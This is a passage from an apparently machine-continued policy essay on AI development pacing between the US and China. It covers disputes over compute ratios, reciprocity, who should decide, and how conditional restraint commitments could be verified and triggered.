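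Critics outside China worry about concentrated power. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted releases and export controls could leave a few companies and US agencies in charge and draw money and attention away from fixing vulnerable computer systems. Advocates of open models published their own open letter days before *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison says that the letter appealed to a tradition, going back to the open-source software movement, of building on existing technology, and that Anthropic did not sign it. Aditya Sinha, an Indian policy specialist, points out in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that every measure Amodei proposes against China would also slow India.

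However, open release carries a military risk, because criminals and armies would get an open hacking model at the same time as hospitals. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

A lab could answer much of the complaint without publishing its weights. It could send details of a flaw to the affected organisations in every country at the same time, and base its restrictions on what customers do instead of who owns them. The second change would make the restrictions harder to enforce, because a customer's purpose is harder to check than its ownership. Neither change would satisfy a government that wants the model itself.

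### Disagreements about facts

Much of the argument depends on how long the American lead would last, and the estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Elbaum gives the United States about three-quarters of the world's high-end computing power and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at 9 to 1 and thinks the United States therefore has room to slow down. ChinaTalk cites an estimate of 16 to 1, but that compares the leading labs instead of the two countries. ChinaTalk also adds about two months to the usual estimate of the lead, because American labs tend to keep their best models in-house for longer.

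The lead could grow if new defences against distillation work. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the changes. Bauschard would ask what kind of lead each of these is, since a country can have the best model and still be short of drones, engineers or electricity.

People also disagree about whether China would reciprocate. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) doubts that it would. He writes that Chinese companies have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they expect AI to take much longer to start improving itself rapidly. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, so they have little reason to slow down for a danger they consider distant. But he sees limited signs that Beijing takes some large-scale risks more seriously, particularly cyberattacks.

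Sinha describes a model of a two-country race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that clarifies what reciprocity would require. In one outcome, both countries would like to pause but each fears that the other will not, much as in the assurance game. In another, the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it. This second outcome ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Sinha criticises Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and only one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. If the model is right, evidence about accidents may encourage reciprocity more than another export control would.

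### Disagreements about values

People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about what labs should do. Suppose everyone accepts that a six-month slowdown would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point and raise the chance of a Chinese military lead by three points. The slowdown is worthwhile only to someone who thinks the catastrophe would be more than three times as bad as the Chinese lead. Nobody can determine that ratio by measuring either country's models. Khlaaf and West would also count the civilians whom unreliable military AI might kill in the meantime, and an Indian official might count the harm of being excluded.

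They also disagree about who should decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, but does not want the head of a company that is winning it to set its pace. Small Wars Journal (2026) objects to "regulation by contract", in which companies and procurement officers negotiate rules for war that neither voters nor legislators have approved. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, criticized public control, warning readers of Amodei's second essay about the officials who would have the power to stop a model and about large labs writing the rules to suit themselves.

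These objections are stronger against some decisions than others. A company has every right to refuse to sell a product it considers unsafe, and it doesn't need voters' approval to do so. It has a much weaker claim to decide how far its country should let a rival catch up, and Amodei's condition about China amounts to a view on that question.

### Conditional restraint

A lab or state might promise restraint as long as others show it too. Amodei's rule of slowing only by the size of the lead is one version, but it is a poor offer to China because it asks China to stay behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that makes it permanently second. He thinks the United States should threaten to throttle China's progress to secure a deal that restrains both countries. Such a threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, or it might confirm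 the Global Times' view of what American caution is for.

To be workable, a promise would have to be about something the promiser controls. A lab can promise to wait 60 days before using a new model to develop the next one, to let evaluators confirm that it waited, and to wait longer if foreign labs do the same. The labs' existing clauses about competitors lack that last part. But a lab cannot promise that its government will wait. If the Pentagon had exclusive use of the model for those 60 days, as Elbaum proposes, a rival would see a military head start instead of restraint. So the state, too, would have to promise that its armed forces would not use the model during the wait.

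The promise also needs a trigger to end it, preferably an event that both sides can observe. Sinha gives the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where countries could not detect them from a distance. For AI, the trigger might be the release of a model that passes an agreed test of hacking ability, or a training run that a meter detects at a declared data centre. Amodei wants to limit the speed at which AI improves itself, but Sinha doubts that anyone can observe it. Even a good power meter might not help, since an AI system doing research looks much like one answering customers' questions.

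The size of the American lead would be a bad trigger for ending restraint. Estimates differ by months, so a lab that wanted to end its restraint could choose the lowest. A secret intelligence report would be worse, because a rival could not check it.

Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be sincere or to be looking for an excuse to leave the arrangement. Each year there is a 10% chance that someone breaks the arrangement, and a sincere state would leave only if that happened. An insincere state would leave 60% of the time. If the reasons are secret, a rival that sees the state leave should put the chance that it was sincere at only one in seven. If everyone can see that someone broke the rules, and both kinds of state would then leave, the rival learns nothing new from the exit and its estimate stays at one half. If the state left without any visible violation, the rival could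 conclude that it was insincere.

The state could make its reasons more believable by giving notice, publishing the evidence, and keeping its response proportionate to the violation. If a Chinese lab skipped a 60-day wait, an American lab might skip its next one and then resume observing the waits. Abandoning every safeguard or giving the armed forces an unfinished model would make the violation look like an excuse.

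Short commitments also limit the damage from cheating. If a violation takes 30 days to detect, a country with a seven-month lead loses at most about a seventh of it. If nobody can check a one-year pause until it ends, that country could lose its whole lead. Jervis recommended small steps for the same reason, though they protect the leader better than the country behind, which has no lead to absorb the loss.

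Conditional restraint suits large training runs and public releases better than small military systems, such as a drone's vision model, because the small systems offer no suitable trigger. If a lab refuses to supply autonomous weapons because its model makes too many mistakes, the model is no more accurate when a foreign army decides to use worse weapons.
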